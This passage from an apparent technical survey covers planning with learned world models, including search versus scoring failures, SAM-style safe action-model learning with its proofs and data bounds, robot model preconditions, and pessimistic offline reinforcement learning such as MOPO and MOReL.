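Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated search failures from scoring failures using simulated tasks with known solutions. Each time the planner failed, they scored the known solution with the planner's own rule. If it scored better than every recorded plan from the search, they counted a search failure, because the planner would have chosen that solution if it had found it. If any recorded plan scored at least as well as the known solution, they counted a scoring failure.

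| Task | World model | Failures | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 | 67 |

In PushT, a disc pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. In Wall, an agent must go through a door into another room, and in Metaworld, a robot arm handles objects. DINO-WM and JEPA-WM are released world models that use the same image encoder.

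A wider search helped when the search itself was causing failures. With four times as many candidates, the planner solved 70 of 96 PushT episodes with DINO-WM, up from 62, and 70 with JEPA-WM, up from 68. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found a much larger gain on the same task when they started from a small search. Their planner made a single plan with JEPA-WM and followed it to the end. It succeeded in 12.5% of episodes after scoring 320 action sequences, and in 67.4% after scoring 9,000. More search is therefore not generally harmful, despite the optimizer's curse. After the larger search, however, the top-scored plan among the final candidates succeeded no more often than one picked from them at random.

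The Metaworld failures came from the model's predictions. When Jia and colleagues applied the scoring rule to what really happened, it separated successes from failures well, reaching 0.94 on the same scale from guesswork to perfect. When they applied it to DINO-WM's predictions, it reached 0.54. In one task, the model predicted that the planner's chosen actions would open a door, but the door stopped halfway.

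On Metaworld, quadrupling the search changed the number of successes out of 112 from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM. The JEPA-WM increase could be chance. Ignoring the model helped more than extra search. For each of 168 new tasks, the researchers retrieved the 30 most similar recordings from demonstrations. The average of the 30 action sequences solved 127 tasks, while letting a model choose one of the 30 solved at most 87.

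The same task can also fail for different reasons with different models. When the researchers reduced the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor to four bits and reran PushT, scoring failures rose from 22% to 91% of all failures on their development tasks.

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, tested whether extra search can spoil an individual decision, using a planner that improves its plan in small updates. The test had 16 cases on PushT, from eight scenes with two related world models each. In every case, the planner first carried out the same ten commands. It then got 4, 8 or 12 updates for the next decision, and 8 for every decision after that.

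The planner succeeded in 9 cases with four updates, 8 with eight and 7 with twelve. The extra updates fixed none of the failed cases and turned two successes into failures, both in the same scene. With one of the models, four updates produced a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, which succeeded. Eight or twelve updates cut the predicted cost to 10.3, but the plan failed. With the other model, a plan with a predicted cost of 21.7 succeeded and one with a predicted cost of 7.5 failed.

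We would expect this if the search were selecting errors, but one scene is not enough to establish it. Chen notes that the distance measure or the later decisions could also be responsible. The planner matters, because in a separate test on 16 scenes Chen's planner solved 8, while another learned planner, LePlanner, solved all 16 with the same world model.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the world model with the real simulator, whose predictions are perfect, to test how much a scoring rule alone can hurt planning. The planner looked five steps ahead and preferred plans that came closest to a target. It succeeded in 92% of Metaworld episodes when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions would have barely helped.

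Good actions don't always bring the robot closer to the target. A gripper may first have to move away to get into position for a grasp. When the goal was far off, the planner succeeded in 30% of episodes, even when it replanned along the way. When given intermediate targets from an expert demonstration, each five steps ahead, it succeeded in 76%.

Whether the prediction or the scoring rule matters more depends on the task. Zhang and Li measured how much worse the top-scored plan was than the best available one, on a scale where 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 means picking at random. When they scored the real outcomes of the final candidates from a small JEPA-WM search instead of the predicted ones, this figure fell from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, a maze task, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on PushT. Even perfect predictions would therefore have improved the choice on PushT only slightly.

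A planner can also score a plan at the wrong moment. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that optimise a long sequence of actions, carry out only the first few, and then plan again. These planners often score the state at the end of the full sequence, which the agent never reaches because it replans first. Scoring the state at the point of replanning instead restored performance on PushT and on TwoRoom, a navigation task.

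On a deceptive version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best scoring rule of this kind reached only 26.5%, whereas a planner that used waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Simply retrieving the nearest recorded example also did well. Vesessook and Yang conclude that planning can fail even when the learned representation is usable.

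## The case for planning only with proven preconditions

If a planner's search tends to find the preconditions missing from its model, one remedy is a model with no missing preconditions. Roni Stern and Brendan Juba proposed this in 2017 and have developed it since with several colleagues. Their approach is meant for settings where a failed action is unacceptable, either because the consequences are too serious or because the agent can't work out a new plan once it has started. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives autonomous vehicles, high-end robotics and medical treatment as examples. An agent in such a setting can't learn by trial and error, so it has to learn from logs of other agents or people. It also needs a guarantee for the whole plan before it takes the first step.

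With limited data, a learner usually can't avoid both overly permissive and overly strict rules, so Stern, Juba and their colleagues accept strict ones. They learn a safe action model from the logs and give it to an off-the-shelf planner, which either returns a plan that works or finds none. Juba and colleagues accept that an agent can instead try an action and correct its model afterwards where failures have minor consequences.

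Safety here means only that the model's predictions are reliable, so a planner using a safe model can still produce a plan that hurts someone if nothing in the problem forbids it. But the planner can enforce further rules, such as keeping the loader out of walkways, and because the predictions are reliable, those rules will also hold during execution. Juba and colleagues contrast this with safe exploration in reinforcement learning, where methods typically try to maximise safety without guaranteeing it and need strong prior knowledge about the environment.

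### The SAM algorithm

Safe Action Model (SAM) learning treats every literal as a precondition until a log proves otherwise. For each action that appears in the logs, it works as follows:

1. Start with every possible literal as a precondition and with no effects.
2. For each recorded use of the action, delete every precondition that was false in the state before.
3. Add as an effect every literal that was false before the action and true after it.

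In the loading example, Load(p) has six possible literals: charged, on_dock(p), in_truck(p) and their opposites. At first the model requires all six, so it forbids Load everywhere. Recharge has no parameters, which leaves only charged and not charged. The three steps of the operator's log then change the model like this:

| Recorded step | Preconditions deleted | Effects added |
|---|---|---|
| Load(a) | not charged, not on_dock(p), in_truck(p) | not charged, not on_dock(p), in_truck(p) |
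| Recharge | charged | charged |
| Load(b) | none | none |

Load(p) now requires charged, on_dock(p) and not in_truck(p), and Recharge requires a flat battery. This is the strictest model that fits the log.

These are the real rules, apart from the harmless condition not in_truck(p). A planner that uses them to get both packages into the truck therefore finds the operator's three-step plan.

The model can also solve problems that the operator never faced. For the new packages c and d, it gives the plan Load(c), Recharge, Load(d), whereas the model without the charged precondition gave a false plan of two lifts. But if the log had ended after the first lift, the model would have no entry for Recharge. The planner could then load one package but would find no plan for loading two.

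SAM never restores a deleted precondition or removes an effect, so extra logs can only make the model more permissive. Once the model matches the real rules, it stays correct. Juba and colleagues contrast this with FAMA, a 2019 algorithm that looks for any model consistent with the logs and may add irrelevant preconditions or drop correct ones as it processes more data. SAM is also fast, since its running time is proportional to the number of recorded steps.

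### Why the plans work

The proof of safety rests on two inclusions. Let pre(A) and eff(A) be the learned preconditions and effects of an action A, and let pre\*(A) and eff\*(A) be the real ones. At every stage of the algorithm,

pre\*(A) ⊆ pre(A) and eff(A) ⊆ eff\*(A).

The learned preconditions thus contain all the real ones, and every learned effect is a real effect. (The prose of Juba and colleagues' proof states the first inclusion backwards, but their formula has it this way round, and the argument needs it.)

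Both inclusions hold before SAM reads any data, when pre(A) contains every literal and eff(A) contains none, and they continue to hold as it learns. SAM deletes a literal from pre(A) only if the literal was false when the action worked, so it never deletes a real precondition. It adds a literal to eff(A) only if the literal became true when the action ran. Only the action could have caused that change, so every effect SAM adds is real.

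Any state that satisfies all the learned preconditions also satisfies the real ones, so the model never allows an impossible action.

The predicted result must also be right. The model contains no false effects, but it may lack a real one that never appeared in the logs. Suppose Load opens the truck's door, but the door was already open before every recorded Load. SAM would keep door_open as a precondition and not add it as an effect. The model would then allow Load only when the door is already open, so the missing effect wouldn't make its prediction wrong.

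The same reasoning covers every missing effect. A real effect is always true after the action, so if it had been false before even one recorded use, SAM would have added it as an effect. If SAM didn't add it, it was true before every recorded use, so SAM keeps it as a precondition.

Since each predicted state is correct, the planner checks the next action against the state that will actually occur, and there are no errors to accumulate, however long the plan is.

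SAM is also no stricter than it has to be. If a supervisor was present at every recorded lift, SAM will require a supervisor, even if the loader works without one. But the logs are also consistent with rules under which Load fails without a supervisor, and under those rules a learner that dropped the requirement would be unsafe. Juba and colleagues use this argument to prove that no model that is provably safe given the same logs can allow more than SAM's does. To solve more problems with the same guarantee, a learner therefore needs more varied logs or outside knowledge, not a cleverer algorithm.

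### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on the following assumptions:

- The logs show every relevant fact in every state without errors, and they show which action ran on which objects.
- An action's effects are not a matter of chance.
- Preconditions and effects are plain lists of literals, with no "or" and no effects that occur only under some condition.
- No action uses the same object for two of its parameters.
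- New problems follow the same rules as the logs.

Juba and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. But if any of the conditions is false, SAM can return an unsafe model without warning.

Suppose the loader can run either on its battery or on a mains cable. In one log it lifts with a full battery and no cable, and in another with a flat battery and the cable plugged in. SAM deletes both charged and plugged_in from the preconditions, so the model allows a lift with no power. Juba and colleagues explain that the algorithm can learn such rules if it also tracks every "or" of k literals. It would then keep the condition "charged or plugged_in", which was true both times. This takes more data, because the main term in the formula for the number of logs is raised to the power k.

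A faulty reading can do similar damage. If the gauge reads flat once during a successful lift, SAM permanently removes "charged" from the lift's preconditions. Juba and colleagues think SAM could be adapted to handle random errors if their rate is known or is the same for every fact, although the model would then be safe only with high probability. If the environment involves chance and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, learning a safe model seems impossible. A real precondition with an unreliable sensor would look the same as a fact that merely tends to be true when the action works.

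Actions that use one object twice create a different kind of ambiguity. If A(x, y) runs with the same object as both x and y, and that object changes, the learner can't tell from the log whether the effect applies to x or to y. An extended version, E-SAM, splits such an action into variants that each apply only where the result is certain. The number of variants can grow exponentially with the number of ambiguous effects.

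### How many logs are enough

A model that forbids nearly everything is safe but useless, so Juba and colleagues also calculate how many logs SAM needs. They assume that problems come at random from a fixed source, and that each log records a working solution to one of them. Let ε be the share of new solvable problems that the user is willing to leave unsolved, and δ the acceptable risk that an unlucky set of logs leaves more than that. Then it is enough to have

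m ≥ (1/ε) × (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

logs. Here N counts the facts that could appear in each action's entry, added up over all actions.

Their example is a small delivery domain with two kinds of fact, a truck being at a location and a package being on a truck. Move(truck, from, to) can mention two facts, the truck being at either location. Load and Unload each have a package, a truck and a location as parameters, so they can also mention two facts each. N is therefore 6. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives

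20 × (12 × 1.0986 + 2.9957) ≈ 323.6,

so 324 logs are enough. The actions in the example also refer to a package being at a location, which this count leaves out. Including it raises N to 8 and the number of logs to 412.

The formula comes from counting the models that SAM might return. In the version with six facts, each fact can appear in the preconditions as true, as false or not at all, and likewise in the effects, so there are at most 3^12, or 531,441, models. A model is bad if more than 5% of solutions contain a step that it forbids. SAM can return a particular bad model only if none of the logs contains such a step, because the step would have made SAM remove the precondition that forbids it.

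With 324 random logs, the chance of this is at most 0.95^324, or about 6 in 100 million. Over all 531,441 models, the total is at most about 3%, below the permitted 5%. If the model isn't bad, it allows every step of the solution to at least 95% of new problems. It also predicts the result of each step correctly, so those solutions are valid plans in the model and a planner can find them.

These percentages describe how often the planner fails to solve a solvable problem. Under the assumptions above, every plan it returns works, whether SAM has learned from 324 logs or one. If future problems come from a different source, the bound no longer applies and the planner may fail to solve far more of them. The plans it does return will still work, as long as the rules are the same.

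Lowering ε takes many more logs than lowering δ. In the example, lowering ε to 1% raises the number of logs to 1,618, whereas lowering δ to 1% raises it only to 356. These are worst-case figures, and much less data is often enough. The formula gives 236 logs for the loading example, but one log produced a model that can solve every loading problem. In tests on 12 benchmark domains, Juba and colleagues found that SAM recovered the real rules from one or two logs.

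The number of objects doesn't appear in the formula, because SAM learns one entry for Load(p) that covers every package. The original algorithm in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* learned each grounded action separately, so a model learned with eight blocks couldn't be used for problems with nine. The difference is large in the Transport benchmark, which has three lifted actions but as many as 3,600 grounded ones.

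*Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) proves that no safe learner can do substantially better than SAM in the worst case. The proof uses a domain that works like a control panel on which every button switches on every lamp. Each log starts with all but one of the lamps on, so pressing a button shows only that it switches on the remaining lamp. A safe learner can't assume that the button switches on the others too. Each problem also specifies which button to use, so the learner has to see most pairings of button and lamp before it can solve most problems. The number of pairings is the number of actions (buttons) times the number of facts (lamps), and SAM's bound grows at the same rate.

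### Preconditions with numbers

A real loader has a battery charge level, and whether it can lift a package may depend on the package's weight. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extended SAM to such cases with an algorithm called N-SAM. It treats each recorded success as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The learned precondition is the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all.

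Suppose the loader has lifted 10 kg at 60% charge, 10 kg at full charge and 30 kg at full charge. N-SAM allows lifts that fall inside the triangle formed by these three points, so it allows 15 kg at 80% charge even though nobody has tried it. It forbids 30 kg at 60% charge, which falls outside the triangle. It also forbids 5 kg at full charge, because nothing in the data shows that lighter packages are easier to lift.

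The proof assumes that the real preconditions are linear inequalities, such as a minimum charge for each kilogram. The states that satisfy these inequalities form a convex region. If that region contains the recorded points, it also contains everything between them, so the triangle lies inside it.

N-SAM learns numeric effects by linear regression. If the new charge depends on the old charge and the weight, the equation has three unknown coefficients, and three suitable lifts determine them exactly. In general, an action with n relevant numbers needs n + 1 suitable observations, and N-SAM forbids the action entirely until it has them.

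An improved version, N-SAM\*, removes this threshold. Mordoch and colleagues give the example of an action that moves a worker from one farm to another. Three numbers are relevant (the workers at each farm and the cost so far), so N-SAM needs four observations. The example has only three, and the destination was empty in all of them. N-SAM\* therefore allows the action only when the destination is empty and the other two numbers lie within the triangle formed by the observations. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner could allow more from the same data. PlanMiner, a numeric learner without a safety guarantee, failed to learn that the first farm must have a worker to send.

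Numeric variables also slow learning, because the running time grows exponentially with the number of them an action involves. N-SAM can learn curved limits by treating products such as charge times weight as extra variables, but this quickly adds dimensions, raising the count from 9 to 54 in one air-travel domain. The researchers' convex hull software could handle at most eight dimensions, so in two of their ten test domains they had to specify which terms mattered.

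For some kinds of precondition, no number of logs can guarantee that a safe learner will solve most problems. One such kind is linear inequalities, which include rules as simple as x ≤ y. Suppose the recorded successes all lie on a circle. However many of them the learner has seen, a straight line could separate any new point on the circle from all of them. The true rule might therefore forbid the new point, so a safe learner must reject it. Separate limits on each number, such as a minimum charge and a maximum weight, don't have this problem.

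The safety proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real software rounds its numbers.

### Effects that depend on conditions

Some effects occur only in certain circumstances. In their work on conditional effects, Mordoch and colleagues describe a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. If the logs contain no such patients, the reaction can't be learned from them, so a safe model has to forbid the medicine for patients with that blood type.

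Conditional-SAM lists every combination of up to n literals that might trigger each effect. If a literal is false after the action, the algorithm crosses out every combination that was true beforehand, since none of them triggered it. If a literal became true, the algorithm crosses out every combination that was false beforehand. This last step relies on each effect of an action having only one possible trigger.

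Several possible triggers for an effect may remain. Suppose an alarm goes off during some lifts, and the trigger could be either a wet floor or an open door. The model then allows a lift if both conditions hold, because the alarm will certainly go off, or if neither holds, because it certainly won't. If only one holds, the model forbids the lift unless the alarm is already on.

The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the size of the conditions, and Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can avoid this in the worst case. Their lower bound contains the factor (F/3n)^n, where F is the number of facts and n is the maximum number of literals in a condition. With 90 facts, this factor is 30 for conditions of one literal, 225 for two and 1,000 for three. Learning is therefore practical only if conditions are short, and a person has to set n in advance.

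### Logs with missing facts

*Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) adapts SAM to logs in which some facts are hidden. If a fact is hidden in every state, no safe model can allow any action, because each action might require that fact to be true or require it to be false.

Their simpler algorithm, PI-SAM, uses a fact only where the log shows its value both before and after an action. A literal that was false before a successful action can't be a precondition, whatever its value afterwards, but it could still be an effect. If PI-SAM deleted the precondition without knowing the value afterwards, the model might allow the action in a state where it has an unpredicted effect. In the truck example, SAM could safely overlook that Load opens the door only because the model still required the door to be open.

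Hidden facts increase the number of logs needed. Let η be the minimum chance that the log shows a relevant fact both before and after an action. The bound is then 1/η times as large. If each fact is visible 30% of the time, independently of the others, η is 0.09 and the bound is about 11 times as large. At 10% visibility, it is 100 times as large. Le and colleagues measured how many recorded steps PI-SAM needed to learn the preconditions in five domains, and the results were close to these ratios:

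| Share of facts visible | Hanoi | Npuzzle | Ferry | Gripper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 30% | 10 | 9 | 42 | 51 | 55 |
| 10% | 95 | 92 | 355 | 476 | 563 |

A second algorithm, EPI-SAM, also uses evidence that spans several steps. If a package was on the dock, two actions followed, and the next visible state shows it in the truck, then at least one of those actions must have put it there. An ordinary action model can't express that one of several actions had an effect without specifying which, so EPI-SAM describes the remaining possibilities as a conformant planning problem. A conformant planner looks for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal under all of them.

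Le and colleagues prove that if EPI-SAM's formulation can't solve a problem, no safe method can solve it from the same logs. The formulation requires a conformant planner instead of an ordinary one. Their experiments tested a simplified version that returned an ordinary action model, so they don't show how well conformant planning works with the full method.

### Chance outcomes and several agents

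If the outcome of an action depends on chance, no learning algorithm can guarantee that every plan will work. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, offer a weaker guarantee. With enough logs, the best strategy under the learned model will succeed nearly as often as the strategies that produced the logs, or more often. If the operators reached their goals 90% of the time, the planner should come close to 90% or exceed it. The guarantee requires the parts of the state to change independently of each other, so it would not cover a loader that tends to drop a package and drain its battery at the same time.

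When several agents act at once, it can be unclear which action caused which effect. Suppose one robot loads a package while another sweeps the floor, and the dock gate is shut in the next recorded state. Either action could have shut it. Mordoch and colleagues use an algorithm called MA-SAM, which records that at least one of the two actions shuts the gate. If another log shows the second robot sweeping alone while the gate stays open, MA-SAM can attribute the effect to loading. If an action's effects remain unclear, the algorithm leaves that action out of the model.

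Two actions that always occur together may therefore never enter the model, however many logs there are. A second version, MA-SAM+, can treat such a pair as a single joint action. Both versions assume that agents don't interfere with each other, so the result of acting together is the sum of the individual effects. This excludes tasks such as two robots lifting a crate that neither could lift alone.

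In the worst case, the number of logs needed grows exponentially with the number of agents that act at once. For ten agents with five actions each, the lower bound on the number of logs contains a factor of 50 if one agent acts at a time, 1,125 if two act at once and 15,000 if three do.

Extra logs can also make MA-SAM's model less useful, which never happens with SAM. Suppose the gate was already shut at every recorded Load. The model requires a shut gate, so it doesn't matter whether loading shuts it. If a new log shows the gate open before a joint step that includes Load and shut after it, a shut gate is no longer a precondition, but the log doesn't show which action shut it. MA-SAM therefore removes Load from the model. In a block-stacking test, the share of problems solved with MA-SAM's model fell to zero when the data grew to 50 joint steps. MA-SAM+ reduces this problem, but its joint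 actions give the planner more options to search, and it runs out of time on some problems.

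## The case for mapping where a model can be trusted

A safe action model has to predict every result exactly. That is feasible for a list of true-or-false facts, but no model of pouring water or gripping a steel rod predicts every position exactly, so a planner that required exact predictions could do nothing. Researchers who work with physical and neural models instead estimate where a model's error is small enough to tolerate, and keep plans inside that trust region. The title of a work on reinforcement learning, *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), summarizes the idea.

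### Model preconditions in robotics

Roboticists call the region where a model can be trusted a model precondition. Unlike an ordinary precondition, it can hold even when the action fails, as long as the model predicts the failure.

LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022), in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, learn this region from a robot's own trials. The robot executes plans and records the state before and after each action. For every recorded step, the researchers work out what the model would have predicted and measure its distance from the real outcome. A small neural network then learns to estimate this distance, d̂(s, a), from the state and action alone. The planner may use the model only where

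d̂(s, a) < d_max,

where d_max is the largest error the task can tolerate. If the estimates are right, the earlier bound on compounding error applies, with d_max as ε and the real environment's stretching factor as L.

LaGrassa and Kroemer penalise underestimates more heavily in training because an underestimate can make the robot drop something, while an overestimate makes the planner avoid a harmless action.

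The robot arm had to put a steel rod into a box or a partly closed drawer. Its planner had a slow physics simulator and two fast geometric models, one of which assumed that a gripped rod stays rigidly attached to the gripper. For each action, the planner used the fastest model whose precondition held, and it dropped the action if no model's precondition held. Planning took 0.4 seconds on average for the box and 3.7 for the drawer, compared with 31 and 103 seconds using the simulator alone.

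The fast gripping model was quicker still on the box task, at 0.2 seconds, but its plans often failed. The plans that scored best often gripped a rod by one end, which the model treated as secure. On the real arm the rod pivoted, and it usually fell on the way or after hitting the box. Plans made with the learned preconditions gripped it near the centre. The tests used only ten starting positions per task, but they show a planner choosing plans that rely on a model's error, and learned preconditions preventing this.

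The simulator was slower than the geometric model but not always more accurate. When the arm picked up a rod, the simulator's prediction was off by 4.7 cm on average, compared with 0.4 cm for the geometric model, because the simulated arm sometimes hit the drawer when the real one did not. Each model therefore needs its own map for each kind of action.

### Choosing which trials to run

Real trials are slow and can make a mess. LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, studied a robot that waters a plant using a model that takes no account of the leaves. Their estimator gives both an expected error μ and a standard deviation σ, and the planner accepts an action only if

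μ(s, a) + βσ(s, a) < d_max.

With β = 2, the estimator must assign a probability of at least about 98% to the error being within tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the expected error of a pour is 0.04. If σ is 0.02, the left side is 0.08 and the planner accepts the pour. If σ is 0.04, the left side is 0.12 and the planner rejects it. Further trials nearby can reduce σ and enlarge the trust region.

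To choose a trial, the planner generates several plans that should reach a goal. The robot then runs one whose steps have low expected error or high uncertainty. It tolerates more risk early in training than later. The map therefore gradually covers the actions the robot will need, such as pouring from below the leaves.

A map can be accurate but useless for planning. In one comparison, a robot that tried random actions learned to classify individual steps well but never found a plan to the goal, because it had too little data along the path there. LaGrassa and colleagues report an improvement of about 80% with the task-oriented method after four real trajectories, although each round of real-world testing had only five problems.

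If something that affects the outcome is missing from the recorded state, such as the position of a branch, it shows up as noise. This raises the estimator's uncertainty and makes the planner more cautious. That is an advantage over SAM, which can return an unsafe model without warning here. But this works only if the hidden factor varies during the trials. If a colleague steadies the package every time, the data won't show that the outcome depends on it.

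### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, to earn as much reward as possible, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only logs of past experience. It can learn a world model from them and practise in simulated runs, but if the policy leads to situations where the model is wrong, no new experience will correct the error. Pessimistic methods therefore treat uncertain steps as worse than the model predicts.

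Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r(s, a) with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the price of uncertainty. They prove that if u is never smaller than the real error, the penalised return in the model is a lower bound on the policy's real return.

The proof starts from the fact that a wrong prediction inflates a policy's return only if the predicted next state is worth more than the real one. If the reward in one step is at most r_max and future rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, no state can be worth more than c = r_max/(1 − γ), so an error of size u inflates the return by at most γcu. Setting λ to γc makes the penalty at least this large at every step. If r_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, λ is 99, and an error of 0.01 brings a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest reward available in a step.

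In practice, nobody has a u that is sure to cover the error. Yu and colleagues train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn separately from the same logs. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, and they set u to the widest of these ranges. They concede that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" and choose λ by tuning.

Many methods instead measure how much the networks disagree, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A predicted range can be wide because the networks have seen too little data, or because the outcome is random, like a dice roll, which stays uncertain however many rolls the logs contain. Disagreement is meant to reflect only the lack of data, since networks trained on plenty of data should agree on the odds.

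*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement to impose a hard limit. If any two networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold, the simulated run moves to a state called HALT, which it can't leave and where it earns a large negative reward, −κ. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

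### How a penalty changes the plan

Suppose the loader earns 10 points for each package it puts in the truck and loses 1 point per action. Its neural model wrongly predicts that it can lift a package when its battery is flat. The logs contain no such lift, so the networks' predictions for it differ and u is 3, compared with 0.1 for every familiar step.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Total u | Score with λ = 1 |
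|---|---|---|---|
| Load(c), Load(d) | 20 − 2 = 18 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| Load(c), Recharge, Load(d) | 20 − 3 = 17 | 0.3 | 16.7 |

Without a penalty, the planner picks the false plan, 18 points to 17. With λ = 1, it picks the plan that works. Any λ above about 0.36 reverses the choice, while at λ = 0.2 the false plan still scores higher. A very high λ causes a different problem, because the planner loads only one package when λ is above 40 and does nothing when it is above 90.

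With MOReL's rule and a threshold of 1, the first plan would enter HALT at the second lift, and a large enough penalty κ would rule out that plan.

### How well pessimism works

Yu and colleagues tested whether a penalised policy can learn a task other than the one recorded in its logs. They took recordings of a simulated half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it had to jump. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 for the same method without a penalty. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, the method scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it.

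The penalty can also lower performance. One set of logs for a hopping robot mixed expert runs with mediocre ones. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, imitating the logs scored 112. The model-based method scored 56 without the penalty and 24 with it. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match the expert even when the logs contain expert behaviour.

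Kidambi and colleagues report average scores of 64 for MOReL and 37 for MOPO across 12 sets of logs. MOReL was ahead on all eight sets for the hopping and walking robots, and MOPO on all four for the half-cheetah. The two methods also train their policies differently, so the hard limit may not explain the gap. In a separate comparison that better isolates the limit's effect, the policy trained without it did well at first but often deteriorated after a few hundred rounds of improvement, while learning with the limit was stable.

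Pessimism can't make up for poor logs. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced the half-cheetah's logs with an equal amount of data from an untrained policy, MOReL's result fell from 6,028 to 2,698.

Newer methods still stop a simulated run when it leaves the region where the model can be trusted. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the run at that point with no further reward, and shows that this is equivalent to planning in a model like MOReL's. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the reward penalty and the usual fixed limit on the length of simulated runs, and instead ends each run once uncertainty becomes unusually high.

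*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar cut-off while training the world model itself, for a four-legged robot. In one example, the resulting model stayed coherent for 160 steps, while a model trained on fixed eight-step runs collapsed. However, policies trained with the two models showed no clear difference. The paper also tested a penalty like MOPO's. A higher λ brought the reward in the world model closer to the reward in a physics simulator, but also lowered the reward in the world model.

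### Shared blind spots

All of these methods need u to be high where the model is wrong. In the loader's logs, the battery was charged at every lift, so a network can fit the data without learning that lifts depend on charge. If no network in the ensemble learns this, they will all predict that the second lift works, and u will be 0.1 there too. The false plan then scores 18 − 0.2λ and the correct one 17 − 0.3λ, so the false plan scores higher at every λ, and raising the penalty widens the gap.

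Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this objection in general terms in *World Action Verifier*, arguing that checks based on a model's own uncertainty, or on disagreement between models, "inherit the blind spots" of what the models have learned. Such checks are fairly reliable where data are plentiful but much less so where data are scarce, which is where a planner needs them most. The lane-keeping agent described earlier had this problem with obstacles.

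Liu, Feng and colleagues propose splitting the check into two parts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next state s′ after action a satisfies

p(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s) × p(a | s, s′).

The first factor is plausibility, or whether s′ is a believable future. A network can learn this from ordinary video with no record of actions, which is far more abundant than robot data. The second is reachability, or whether action a would lead from s to s′. An inverse model learns to infer the action from the two states, using only the few features that the action affects.

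The verifier runs these parts in a loop:

1. A generator trained on video proposes several plausible future states.
2. The inverse model infers an action that should lead to each one.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action.
4. The robot executes the action whose predicted result is furthest from the proposed state, and adds the outcome to the training data.

The world model comes last because it tends to be the least reliable part when robot data are scarce. If it came first, its errors would give the inverse model unrealistic states to work from. Liu, Feng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear system, that the inverse model has the greatest advantage when the action affects only a small part of a large scene, the rest of the scene changes at random, and there are few labelled examples.

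In a grid-based game, the method chose its training data about as well as an oracle with access to the world model's true errors. Across nine tasks in the game and in robot simulators, it needed half as much data as earlier methods. It also improved policies by about 22% in settings with new objects and interactions.

These experiments tested the verifier for choosing data, not for approving plans. Choosing data only requires ranking the likely errors, but defining a trust region requires estimating their size. The inverse model also learns from the same labelled robot data as the world model, so it can have blind spots too. If neither the logs nor the videos show a lift with a flat battery, the generator may propose a loaded package, the inverse model may infer Load, and the world model may predict success, so all three outputs would be consistent but wrong.

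### Predicting where a model will hallucinate

A model's internal signals can still be informative, at least on familiar tasks. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks. They define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what happens. Some hallucinations begin before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. In others, the predicted future hardly changes when the action does, or something impossible happens, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

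These errors were concentrated in states that the training data rarely covered. Hansen and Wang predicted them using three signals that need no extra training:

- how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and back
- how much a prediction keeps shifting during the steps in which the model refines it
- how much predictions vary when the model starts from different random noise

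They divided each signal by the usual amount of motion in the scene, since busy scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal correlated at about 0.8 with the size of the error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 at detecting ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 at detecting scenes that had gone wrong. But the amount of motion alone scored 0.93 at detecting scenes that had gone wrong, so the signals added almost nothing there.

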